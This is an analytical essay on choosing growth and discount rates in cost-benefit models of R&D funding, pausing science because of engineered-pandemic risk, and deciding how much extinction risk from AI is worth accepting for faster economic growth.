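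Fieldhouse and Mertens also tried assuming that R&D capital never loses value. A 1% increase in government R&D capital then raises TFP by 0.18% instead of 0.11%, and a 1% increase in the nondefense half raises it by about 0.09%. If the nondefense stock normally grew 3% a year, missing one year would lower TFP by about 0.27% permanently, which is almost exactly Clancy's figure. But Fieldhouse and Mertens observe only the 15 years after each budget change, and the benefits in Clancy's model arrive much later, so he has to assume that they last.

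### Crediting all growth to research and development

Jones and Summers avoid estimating science's share by crediting all growth in income per person to R&D. They compare the value of a year's growth with the cost of a year's R&D:

benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ (R&D spending ÷ GDP)

Here g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate, meaning how much less a dollar counts for each year we have to wait for it. Dividing g by r gives the present value of being g percent richer forever. Leaving out r gives an annual return, g ÷ (R&D spending ÷ GDP). Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5%, and R&D spending of 2.7% of GDP. The other rows below use different growth rates:

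| Growth credited to R&D | Benefit per dollar | Benefit per dollar, with a 20-year delay | Annual return, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | $14.80 | $5.50 | 74% |
| 1.8% | $13.30 | $4.90 | 67% |
| 1.0% | $7.40 | $2.70 | 37% |

Halving the growth rate halves the benefit, but R&D still looks like an excellent investment. The 1% row is the better estimate, because R&D didn't cause the growth that came from longer schooling. Even this row may overstate the return, since innovation has costs besides R&D. In a survey covering 28 countries, European firms reported that R&D made up only 55% of their innovation spending.

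The method gives an average for all R&D, so it can't show whether government research does better or worse than private research, as Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. But we can use the average to check his 25% figure. Basic research is about 17% of American R&D spending. If it produces 25% of technological progress, each dollar spent on it produces about 1.5 times as much progress as the average R&D dollar.

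Fieldhouse and Mertens's returns look far higher than that. They estimate that nondefense government research returns 140–210% a year, against Jones and Summers's average of 67%. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, shows that the figures are compatible if other research earns less:

| Type of R&D | Share of spending | Annual return | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 54% | 55% | 30 points |
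| Defense | 26% | 25% | 6 points |
| Nondefense government | 20% | 175% | 35 points |
| **All R&D** | **100%** | | **71%** |

This works only if we attribute 1.8% growth to R&D. If we attribute 1% instead, the average return is 37%. Nondefense government research would account for 35 percentage points of that, leaving only about 2 points for the other 80% of spending.

The conflict comes mostly from comparing returns that last for different lengths of time. Jones and Summers's return continues forever, while Fieldhouse and Mertens's shrinks by 16% a year as research goes out of date. At a 7% discount rate, the total benefit per dollar is $7.43 in Fieldhouse and Mertens's central estimate and $7.60 in CBO's. Jones and Summers's formula gives $9.50 at 1.8% growth and $5.30 at 1%, before allowing for any delay. If ideas add 1% a year, nondefense government research is worth about 1.4 times as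 much per dollar as average research, close to the 1.5 times that Clancy's 25% implies for basic research.

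## Choosing growth and discount rates together for the far future

An engineered pandemic could kill everyone, and the loss would then include all the later years that people would have lived. Clancy's basic comparison of a one-year pause in science with no pause leaves out those years. He adds them in an extension, where growth also affects how much they would have been worth.

### The cost of one more year of danger

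Clancy puts the chance of entering a new era, in which past trends are no guide, at 2% a year. In his basic model, a pause affects neither the chance of reaching that new era nor how good it would be, so the new era drops out of the comparison. This no longer works if humanity can go extinct first. Without a pause, dangerous biology arrives a year sooner and everyone spends one more year exposed to it. The expected loss is:

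loss = dₓ × q × V

Here dₓ is the annual chance of extinction once the dangerous biology exists, and V is the total welfare of everyone who would live in the new era. The chance of reaching that era before extinction is q = (1−p) ÷ (1−p(1−dₓ)), where p = 0.98 is the chance that the present era lasts another year. Under the forecasts he uses, q is about 0.99 or higher, so the loss is very close to dₓ × V.

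Clancy measures V in years of present world welfare. One such year is 8 billion people times 2 units each. He takes the extinction risks from a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) debated with subject experts:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual extinction risk | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Benefit of a year of science, ignoring extinction | 11 days of world welfare | 8 days of world welfare |
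| Break-even value of the future | 18,967 years | 95 years |
| Break-even value, simpler health model | 90,964 years | 472 years |

The benefits in days follow from Clancy's break-even values. Eleven days is about 0.03 years, and dividing that by a risk of 1 in 625,000 gives about 19,000 years. If the future is worth more than 19,000 years, the pause is better. In the simpler health model, a year of science permanently raises population growth. Clancy prefers the other model, in which medical gains shrink over time.

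Most people would probably say that humanity has more than 95 good years ahead, so the case for a pause is strong under the experts' forecast. The superforecasters' numbers are harder to judge. Clancy mentions that the economist Tyler Cowen expects about ten billion people to live on Earth for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If people became ten times as rich, a year of life would be worth 2 + ln 10 = 4.3 units instead of 2, and eight billion people would reach the lower superforecaster break-even in under 9,000 years. A one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could by itself be worth a million years.

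Better science might also make biology safer. Clancy calculates that a year of science would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2% to offset the extra year of danger. He assumes it cuts the risk by only 0.26%, in line with how much science reduces ordinary mortality.

Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right. One of his reasons is that biosecurity experts in an earlier study gave probabilities that implied 1.2 to 5.4 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and apparently only one happened. Even if the experts are right this time, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made. If they haven't, he sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce extinction risk by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is too dangerous.

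He doesn't turn these odds into a single break-even value, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. But these odds imply a break-even value of about 1,900 years if the other expert scenarios add no extinction risk. That is a tenth of the superforecasters' figure, because a 6% chance of the experts' risk is still greater than the total risk the superforecasters estimate.

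### What a growing future is worth

To compare these break-even values with an actual future, Clancy supposes that the population stays constant and incomes grow from today's level at a steady rate G. With log utility, a year of life t years from now is worth 2 + tG units, or 1 + tG/2 times as much as a year today. He multiplies this by ρᵗ, where ρ is a discount factor slightly below 1 (and has nothing to do with the ρ in the formula for bond yields). If ρ is 0.998, each year counts 0.2% less than the year before. Adding up all the years gives:

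V = (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) + (G/2) × (ρ + 2ρ² + 3ρ³ + …)

The first series adds up to 1/(1−ρ) and the second to ρ/(1−ρ)², so:

V = 1/(1−ρ) + (G/2) × ρ/(1−ρ)²

The first term is the value of the future if incomes never rose, and the second is the value added by growth. At a discount rate of 1.4%, the first term is 71 years. Growth of 1% adds 25 years and growth of 2% adds 50, for totals of about 97 and 122. At a discount rate of 0.054%, the first term is 1,850 years, but growth of 1% adds about 17,100. The total is about 19,000 years at 1% growth and 36,000 at 2%.

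Growth matters much more at the lower discount rate because people then give substantial weight to distant centuries, when incomes have compounded for longer. As a rule of thumb, the second term is larger than the first when G is more than twice the discount rate.

Clancy picks these two discount rates because they make a future with 1% growth worth roughly 19,000 years and 95 years respectively, the break-even values in his preferred model. His paper gives a discount factor of 0.99526 for the second case, but the correct factor for his stated rate of 1.4% is about 0.986. A factor of 0.99526 corresponds to a rate of 0.47% and would make the future worth about 430 years.

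Davidson's discount rate of 0.2% lies between the two. It makes the future worth about 1,750 years at 1% growth and 3,000 at 2%. Both figures are far above the experts' break-even values and far below the superforecasters', so the choice of growth rate doesn't change the conclusion for someone who fully trusts either group. It does for someone who shares Clancy's mixed odds, because the break-even value is then 1,900 years, which lies between the two figures.

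A fair comparison has to use 2% growth for both the benefits of science and the value of the future. The people whom medical research saves would then be richer too. By a rough calculation, this raises the benefits of science by about a sixth and the mixed break-even value to about 2,200 years. The future with 2% growth is still worth more than that. In this case, choosing 2% instead of 1% changes the answer from continuing science to pausing it, although a modest change in the odds could do the same.

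### Growth that fades

The case for 2% is that extinction would also end growth from schooling and other sources besides new ideas. But those sources are running out, so 2% is too high a rate to assume forever. A model can let this part of growth stop after a while.

Suppose that other sources add 1% a year for another 30 years and then nothing. Income ends up about 35% higher than it would otherwise have been, and stays 35% higher. With log utility, this level effect is worth ln 1.35 = 0.30 units in every later year, or 15% of what a year of life is worth today. Putting this and some other paths into the same sum gives the value of the future in years of present world welfare:

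| Growth in income per person | Discount rate 0.054% | Discount rate 0.2% | Discount rate 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,850 | 500 | 71 |
| 1% now, fading towards zero | 2,900 | 700 | 83 |
| 1% forever | 19,000 | 1,750 | 97 |
| 2% for 30 years, then 1% | 19,200 | 1,820 | 105 |
| 2% forever | 36,000 | 3,000 | 122 |

Thirty years of extra growth add about 1% to the value of the future at the lowest discount rate. At a discount rate of 1.4%, they add 9%, about a third of what permanent 2% growth would add. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the future is worth 1,820 years, which is again below the mixed break-even value, so the argument for a pause depended on the extra growth lasting.

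The fading path follows from the equation for ideas when θ is one third and the number of researchers stays constant. At the lowest discount rate, this future is worth less than a sixth as much as one with 1% growth forever. Its value would reach 19,000 years only if the discount rate were about 0.01%. Whether ideas can keep adding 1% a year therefore matters far more than whether schooling adds a bit more in the next few decades.

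At a discount rate of 0.054% a year, half of the total weight falls on years more than 1,280 years from now. After 1,280 years, growth of 1% a year would make people about 350,000 times as rich as they are today, and growth of 2% about 100 billion times. It's hard to see what evidence could support either number.

The large gap between 1% and 2% also depends on log utility. If curvature γ is 2 and a year of life today is still worth 2 units, no amount of wealth can make a year worth more than 3. At the lowest discount rate, the future is then worth about 2,730 years with 1% growth forever and 2,750 with 2%. (The break-even values would change too, since extra income would do less good.)

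### The Ramsey rule

So far the discount rate has applied to welfare. Governments usually discount money, which needs a different rate. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, explains the standard way to find it, the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + γg

This formula has the same form as the one for bond yields, but it describes how a government should weigh the future, regardless of what investors do. Here r is the discount rate for money, g is growth in consumption per person, and δ is pure time preference, which replaces investors' impatience.

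Suppose γ is 1, incomes grow 2% a year and δ is 0.5%. An extra dollar next year does 2% less good because people are richer, and we discount that good by 0.5% because it comes later. So a benefit next year must be about $1.025 to be worth $1 now.

The choice of r can decide a policy debate. The economist Nicholas Stern used δ = 0.1%, γ = 1 and g = 1.3% to get a rate of 1.4%, and argued for immediate, large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus used δ = 1%, γ = 2 and g = 2% to get 5%, and argued for starting slowly. Greaves attributes almost all of their disagreement to the difference in r.

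The rule makes it easy to count growth twice. Clancy's utility function already allows for rising incomes, so the total should be discounted at δ. Using r instead would treat future people's lives as less valuable because they are richer. With δ at 0.4% and log utility, the mistake looks like this:

| Growth | r | Value of the future, discounted at δ | Value of the future, wrongly discounted at r |
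|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 561 years | 97 years |
| 2% | 2.4% | 873 years | 59 years |

When discounted correctly, both futures are worth more than either of the experts' break-even values. With the discounting mistake, the first future barely reaches the lower break-even value and the second falls short of it. The mistake also makes faster growth appear to worsen the future, which is a good sign that the calculation is wrong.

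Clancy comes close to this mistake when he judges whether his discount rates are reasonable. He compares them with the 1.1% that Circular A-4, the US government's 2023 guidance, recommended for the most distant costs and benefits, but that rate is for discounting money. If incomes grow 1% a year and utility is logarithmic, the Ramsey rule leaves only 0.1% for discounting welfare. The future is then worth about 6,000 years, compared with about 130 if the full 1.1% is applied to welfare. The US government also revoked the guidance in 2025 and went back to rates of 3% and 7%, according to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026).

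### What belongs in the discount rate on welfare

Many economists and philosophers think that pure time preference should be zero, because curing a headache does the same good in any year. The best-known objection is that this would demand too much of people alive now. Greaves cites a calculation by Kenneth Arrow in which a zero rate would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations, who would be richer anyway. One reply is to choose a higher γ, which reduces the value of giving more to rich descendants without treating their welfare as less important.

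Even with no pure time preference, some discounting makes sense because the future might not happen. Stern's 0.1% represents the annual chance that humanity goes extinct for reasons unrelated to climate change. This differs from an individual's chance of dying. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who care about their children can partly hedge against their own deaths by having them, which doesn't help if everyone dies. In Clancy's extension, the discount rate should cover only extinction risks that the new era would bring, since dₓ already covers the engineered pandemics.

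The Ramsey rule is also unsuitable for valuing extinction. It measures what one more dollar is worth to people whose incomes we already know, so it works for small changes. Greaves notes that large changes require directly comparing total welfare in the futures with and without the change, as Clancy's sum does. Freeman and Groom, who reviewed discounting for the UK Treasury, recommend this kind of analysis instead of discount rates for anything more than 125 years away.

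### Changing growth means changing the discount rate

For smaller projects, where the Ramsey rule does apply, the growth rate determines both how large future benefits will be and how heavily to discount them, so anyone who changes it in one place has to change it in the other.

Suppose that a policy will raise incomes by a quarter of a percent in 50 years, for someone who would earn $50,000 today. With log utility and δ at 0.5%:

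| Growth used for the benefit | Growth used in r | Benefit in 50 years | Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | $336 | 2.5% | $98 |
| 1% | 1% | $206 | 1.5% | $98 |
| 1% | 2% | $206 | 2.5% | $60 |

The first two rows agree because a smaller benefit goes to a poorer person, who needs it more. The value in the last row is almost 40% lower only because the modeller updated one number and forgot to update the other.

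The UK Treasury's discount rate of 3.5% consists of 0.5% for time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. The 2% is the average growth in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5% instead, and warn that some departments already estimate future benefits using a different growth rate from the one in the discount rate.

The Treasury avoids counting growth twice when it values health. It measures health benefits in units of welfare and discounts them at 1.5%, which leaves out the 2% for growth. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money and use the ordinary rate, for consistency. The two methods give nearly the same answer if the money value of health rises by about 2% a year, because that increase cancels the growth term in the discount rate.

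### When nobody knows the growth rate

A modeller who can't decide between growth rates can use several and average the results. With log utility, welfare rises in proportion to the growth rate, so only the mean rate matters, as long as growth doesn't affect the chance of extinction. For example, an even chance of 1% or 2% growth forever is worth the same as 1.5% for certain. Both are worth about 27,500 years at the lowest discount rate.

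With log utility, the growth rate to use is the mean of the possible growth rates, not the growth rate of mean income. Suppose that growth will be either 0% or 2% for the next century, with equal chances. People will end up either no richer or 7.2 times as rich, so mean income will be 4.1 times today's. Steady growth of 1.4% would produce that mean income, but the gamble is only as good as steady growth of 1%, the mean of the two rates.

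With more curvature, the bad outcome counts for more. If γ is 2, the same gamble is only as good as steady growth of about 0.6%, because the gain from becoming seven times as rich is fairly small. Uncertainty is then a reason to use a growth rate below the average forecast.

Uncertain growth changes the discount rate for money even with log utility, because an extra dollar is worth most if people turn out to be poor. In the same example, with δ at zero, the right discount rate for a guaranteed dollar is about 0.6% a year over 100 years and 0.2% a year over 300 years. The rate keeps falling over longer horizons, towards the rate for the worst case. Greaves traces this result to the economist Martin Weitzman.

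Ordinary booms and recessions don't make discount rates fall much with time, because they average out. Freeman and Groom studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that only the possibility of long-lasting slow growth has much effect. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 3% for standard projects, falling to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75.

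For extinction, uncertainty about the discount rate on welfare matters much more than uncertainty about growth. Suppose someone expects 1% growth and gives even odds to discount rates of 0.054% and 1.4%. Averaging the rates gives 0.73%, which makes the future worth about 230 years, but averaging the future's value under each rate gives about 9,500 years. Philosophers disagree about whether to average over doubts about ethics as we would over doubts about facts. If we do, even a 10% chance that the lower rate is right makes the future worth about 2,000 years, slightly more than the mixed break-even value.

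## Setting baseline growth when AI brings both faster growth and extinction risk

Clancy can mostly ignore growth from schooling, but someone deciding whether to build an AI that might kill everyone can't, because extinction would end that growth too. The baseline is the growth people would get if they didn't build the AI.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) begins with an AI that people can switch on and off. While it runs, incomes grow 10% a year and humanity faces a 1% annual chance of extinction. When people switch it off, the growth and the risk both stop, and incomes stay at the level they have reached. The only choice is how many years to run it. Jones made up the 1% figure to illustrate the trade-off.

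Comparing income with lives requires a value for a year of life. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which economists value the life of a typical 40-year-old American. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI therefore gains 10% of a year's consumption and costs 1% × 6 = 6%, for every future year. That is worth doing at first. But a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption as people get richer, and they should stop when:

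value of a year of life = growth from AI ÷ annual extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the logarithm of how many times as rich people have become, so it reaches 10 only when they are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If curvature γ is 2, the value reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

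If the annual risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of their utility function.

Baseline growth in this model is zero, which exaggerates the case for running the AI. Thomas Houlden, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lets incomes grow 2% a year whenever the AI is off. The best running time falls from 37 years to 15. (It starts at 37 and not 40 because Houlden uses a γ of 1.01 in place of exact log utility.)

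With log utility, the stopping rule becomes:

value of a year of life = (AI growth − baseline growth) ÷ annual risk − baseline growth ÷ discount rate

Baseline growth enters twice. It reduces what people gain from running the AI, since they would have had some growth anyway. It also makes the future more valuable, and extinction would destroy that future. With 10% AI growth and a 1% annual risk, the rule gives these running times:

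| Baseline growth | Discount rate 4% | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| 1% | 27.5 years | 25 years | 20 years |
| 2% | 15 years | 10 years | never run it |

In the last column, raising baseline growth from 1% to 2% changes the decision from running the AI for 20 years, and accepting an 18% chance of extinction, to leaving it off.

The baseline matters much less if AI brings 30% growth. In that case, with a 4% discount rate, including 2% baseline growth shortens the running time only from 80 years to 72. Houlden also finds modest effects when AI growth is that fast.

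### The highest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's fuller model replaces the switch with a single decision. People either adopt AI permanently or never adopt it. Adoption brings an immediate, one-time risk of extinction, and if humanity survives, incomes grow 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest risk worth taking is:

1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI)

To value a future, Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year and counts each year 2% less than the one before. One point of this is time preference, after allowing for births, and the other is a 1% annual death rate. Calling this effective discount rate k and the growth rate g, the value with log utility is:

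6/k + g/k²

With k at 2%, a future without growth is worth 300 years of today's consumption. Growth of 2% adds 50, for a total of 350, and growth of 10% adds 250, for a total of 550. The highest acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − 350/550, or about 36%.

If γ is 2, the value is instead:

7/k − 1/(k + g)

However fast growth is, the value of the future cannot exceed 7/k, which is 350. A future with 2% growth is worth 325 and one with 10% growth is worth about 342, so the highest acceptable extinction risk for raising growth from 2% to 10% is only 4.9%.

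The table repeats the calculation with a 1% baseline and everything else unchanged. It also includes Jones's case in which AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200:

| Baseline growth | What AI brings | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% growth | 36.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 10% growth | 40.9% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 10% growth and half the deaths | 58.6% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
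| 1% | 10% growth and half the deaths | 61.5% | 30.9% | 27.5% |

A slower baseline raises the acceptable extinction risk from AI in every column. When γ is 2, halving the baseline from 2% to 1% raises the acceptable risk by half. That is a slightly larger increase than from keeping the 2% baseline and assuming a singularity, in which incomes become infinite at once. Jones finds that such a singularity would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

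The baseline matters much less if AI also extends lives. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which by itself makes the future worth a third more and justifies a 25% risk of extinction. This gain has no ceiling, because added years of life are measured in the same units as the years that extinction would destroy.

This result depends on how the model counts people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also means a larger population, and the extra people count as a benefit. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and would accept less risk than the table shows.

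### Why the baseline matters more when curvature is high

With log utility, 10% growth adds 250 to the value of the future. One point of baseline growth adds only 25, so lowering the baseline by one point raises the gain from AI from 200 to 225, or by an eighth.

With γ at 2, most of the benefit of wealth comes from the first few doublings, which people would eventually get even without AI. At 2% growth, the future is worth 25 less than the ceiling, and AI closes about 17 of that gap by making people rich sooner. At 1% growth, the gap is 33 and AI closes 25 of it. Lowering baseline growth from 2% to 1% therefore raises the gain from AI by about half, while the value of the future that people put at risk hardly changes.

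Part of the effect comes from assuming that AI raises growth by more, from 1% to 10% instead of from 2% to 10%. If AI always adds eight percentage points, it raises growth from 1% to 9%, and the acceptable risk is 38.1% with log utility, 7.1% with γ at 2 and 3.1% with γ at 3.

In the log case, eight extra points of growth are worth 200 whether or not schooling adds another point to both futures, so baked-in growth cancels out of the gain, as it does in Clancy's comparison. But it still increases the loss, because with the extra point, people who adopt AI risk losing a future worth 550 instead of 525. The same gain therefore justifies a smaller risk when baked-in growth is included.

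A modeller can easily make the mistake of removing temporary sources of growth from the baseline but not from the AI forecast. They might set the baseline at 1% because new ideas account for half of past growth. But forecasts of 10% growth with AI usually cover all growth, including whatever schooling and employment contribute. Comparing 1% with 10% therefore credits AI with gains from schooling that people would have had anyway. With log utility, this mistake accounts for 2.8 points of the 4.5-point rise in acceptable risk.

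Removing the temporary sources from both sides corrects this but leaves another error, which is larger when curvature is high. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk is still 7.1%, compared with 4.9% at the full baseline, because the calculation leaves out schooling that people who refused AI would still get.

It is better to forecast total growth in each future, with temporary sources ending when they are likely to run out. If the baseline is 2% for 30 years and 1% afterwards, the acceptable risk is about 39% with log utility, 5.6% with γ at 2 and 2.1% with γ at 3. For every γ above 1 in the table, the acceptable risk is closer to its value under permanent 2% growth than under permanent 1% growth. Temporary growth matters much more here than in Clancy's calculations about the far future, because an effective discount rate of 2% puts half of the total weight on the next 35 years.

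A more patient planner would accept less risk, but the acceptable risk would depend more on the baseline growth rate. Jones lowers the effective discount rate to 0.55% and finds that, with γ at 2, the planner would accept a risk of only 3.1% even in exchange for a singularity. With a 1% baseline, the planner would accept 5.1%. As the discount rate approaches zero, halving the baseline doubles the acceptable risk, although the risk approaches zero under both baselines.

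### The baselines that other models use

Few models of AI risk explain their baseline at any length, but Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give more reasons than most. They study AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people, and argue that growth would explode only if people also handed it the important decisions. In their baseline, people stay in charge and incomes grow 1.75% a year, a rate approximated from historical data. They note that ageing populations, diminishing returns to research and the cost of cutting carbon emissions might slow growth, though more limited kinds of AI could partly offset this.

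With AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction under log utility. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept 0.28%. (The paper's text has 0.0028%, but its table lists 0.0028 as a proportion.) With γ at 2, the accepted risk is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's figure.

Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risk is only 0.28% mainly because of how they value life, not because of their baseline growth rate. They set the value of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million at Jones's $40,000 a year. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. Lowering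 the baseline from 1.75% to 1% as well would raise it only to 18%. Anyone comparing the two papers should therefore look at the value of life before the growth rate.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) set their baseline by extending the 1950–2024 trend in world income per person to 2050. They plot five AI scenarios against it, from modest growth to extinction. The world trend includes catch-up growth in poorer countries, which should slow. O'Neill and colleagues point out that growth in wealthy countries has been falling, which is another reason not to extend the trend. They doubt that extra income does much for people whose needs are already met. In Jones's model, that view corresponds to a highly curved utility function and a low tolerance for risk.

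| Model | Growth without AI | Growth with AI | Basis for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 2% | 10%, or infinite | US growth over 150 years |
| Houlden | 2% | 10% or 30% | some growth would continue without AI |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1.75% | 5% to 40% | historical data |
| O'Neill and colleagues | world trend since 1950 | varies by scenario | extending the trend |

Past growth may be too high a baseline for a world that rejects AI. If major inventions kept growth at 2%, AI may simply be the next one, a possibility Jones raises in slides for a 2025 talk at the IMF. A country that refused AI would then lose what sustains the trend, and its growth would fall below 2%.

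This is a better reason for a lower baseline than the argument from growth accounting, because it concerns what would happen without AI. But it doesn't justify 1%. CBO forecasts growth of about 1.6% and credits 0.1 points of that to AI, which leaves 1.5%. With that baseline and Jones's other assumptions, the acceptable risk is 38.6% with log utility, 5.9% with γ at 2 and 2.4% with γ at 3. The right baseline also depends on which AI systems people refuse, since a country that banned only the most dangerous ones would keep the growth that other AI provides.

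Some questions about AI risk don't require a baseline growth rate. In the same slides, Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, this would be about 5% of GDP a year. The calculation uses only what people alive today would pay to stay alive, so it doesn't depend on future incomes. It leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk, which Jones considers separately.

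### When standing still is also dangerous

In Jones's model, people who refuse AI face no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this is wrong if any dangerous technology already exists. A world that stopped developing new technology would still have nuclear weapons. Even a 0.1% annual risk gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

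A small extinction risk that AI could remove can matter more than the baseline growth rate. Suppose that the world without AI faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction and that AI, if it goes well, would remove it. With γ at 2 and a 2% baseline, the acceptable risk from AI rises from 4.9% to 9.6%, twice the increase from halving baseline growth. But AI might add to the other dangers instead of removing them, and the calculation would then favour refusing it.

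Faster growth can reduce risk by shortening the time a society spends at a dangerous stage. In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the annual risk depends only on how advanced technology is. For example, a society might be able to engineer viruses before it can detect and stop them. Suppose this dangerous stage lasts until technology has doubled, and the risk is 0.1% a year. At 2% growth, the stage lasts 35 years and the chance of catastrophe is 3.4%, compared with 70 years and 6.7% at 1% growth.

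Speeding up technology can't raise the total risk under this assumption. If technology will eventually make people safe, they reach safety sooner; otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. But this holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. If dangerous technology accelerates while vaccines and institutions develop at their old pace, faster growth can make survival less likely.

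### Getting rich enough to buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first assumption gives no reason to expect later stages to be safer, but Aschenbrenner (2020) gives one in *Existential risk and growth*. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Annual risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the next few years more dangerous but improves the odds of long-term survival.

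In the model in a 2019 draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, workers and scientists produce either ordinary goods, which add to risk, or safety goods, which reduce it. If safety goods reduce risk more strongly than ordinary goods increase it, risk falls as the economy grows, even when the share of people working on safety stays the same. If ordinary goods have the stronger effect, risk falls only if society moves people into safety work quickly enough. If that imbalance is too large and new ideas become hard to find too quickly, even the best allocation of people can't prevent an eventual catastrophe.

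In this draft, long-run growth depends on population growth, as in other semi-endogenous models. If growth from ideas fades as populations stop growing, society would also take longer to become rich enough to want much safety.

A summary of David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* describes one objection, that the most worrying risks come from new technology rather than consumption. Spending less on ordinary goods wouldn't make an engineered virus less deadly. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond by making risk depend on technology and on how much consumption people give up to control the risk, for instance by banning dangerous processes or paying for pandemic detection.

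For example, suppose that in this version annual risk doubles when technology doubles, that halving the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves cuts risk to a quarter, and that γ is 2. In the long run, each doubling of technology leads people to reduce that share by 37%. They still consume 26% more, because possible consumption has doubled, and annual risk falls by 21%. Technology doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 70 years at 1%. If annual risk starts at 0.1%, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 14% at 2% growth and 26% at 1%.

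Technology in this model creates new dangers and also makes people rich enough to pay for protection. Growth accounting can separate these effects, because growth from schooling or better use of talent mostly just makes people richer. A modeller should use growth from new ideas, about 1%, for the speed at which dangerous inventions arrive. All income growth counts towards the speed at which people become willing to pay for safety, so 1.5% or 2% is more suitable there. Using a single rate for both either exaggerates how fast the dangers arrive or understates how fast people can afford to deal with them.

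Wealth also may not make countries safer when they fear one another. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's draft, argues that governments will pay for dangerous weapons and technology to avoid conquest, however rich they are. This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, since companies and countries are already racing to develop it. Faster growth would then shorten the dangerous period only if something other than wealth ended the rivalry.

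### Danger that comes from moving fast

Developing a new technology can itself be dangerous, like running an experiment that might go wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each experiment has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never doing them avoids it. If rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk.

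There can then be a growth rate that minimises risk. Suppose that existing technology causes a 0.1% annual risk, and that progress adds 0.01% multiplied by the square of the growth rate in percent. These figures are invented. The total risk while technology doubles is:

| Growth in technology | Annual risk | Years to double | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 70 | 7.4% |
| 2% | 0.14% | 35 | 4.8% |
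| 3.2% | 0.20% | 22 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 1.10% | 7 | about 7.5% |

The safest growth rate is about 3.2%. Growth of 10% with AI is about as dangerous as a 1% baseline, but more than one and a half times as dangerous as a 2% baseline. The choice of baseline therefore affects whether AI appears to make this world riskier.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, so the trade-off that Jones studies does not arise. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one for 10% growth from AI, because nobody has measured how quickly the risk rises with the growth rate.

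### Pauses that last months

The baseline growth rate matters little when deciding whether to delay AI briefly. Houlden considers a six-month pause during which safety research lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI raises growth to 30%. The pause costs about 14% of income if incomes grow 2% during it and 14.5% if they grow 1%.

Houlden finds that the pause is worthwhile only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. With high curvature, people would run the AI for only a few years, so making it slightly safer benefits them less. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in the cases where it does harm.

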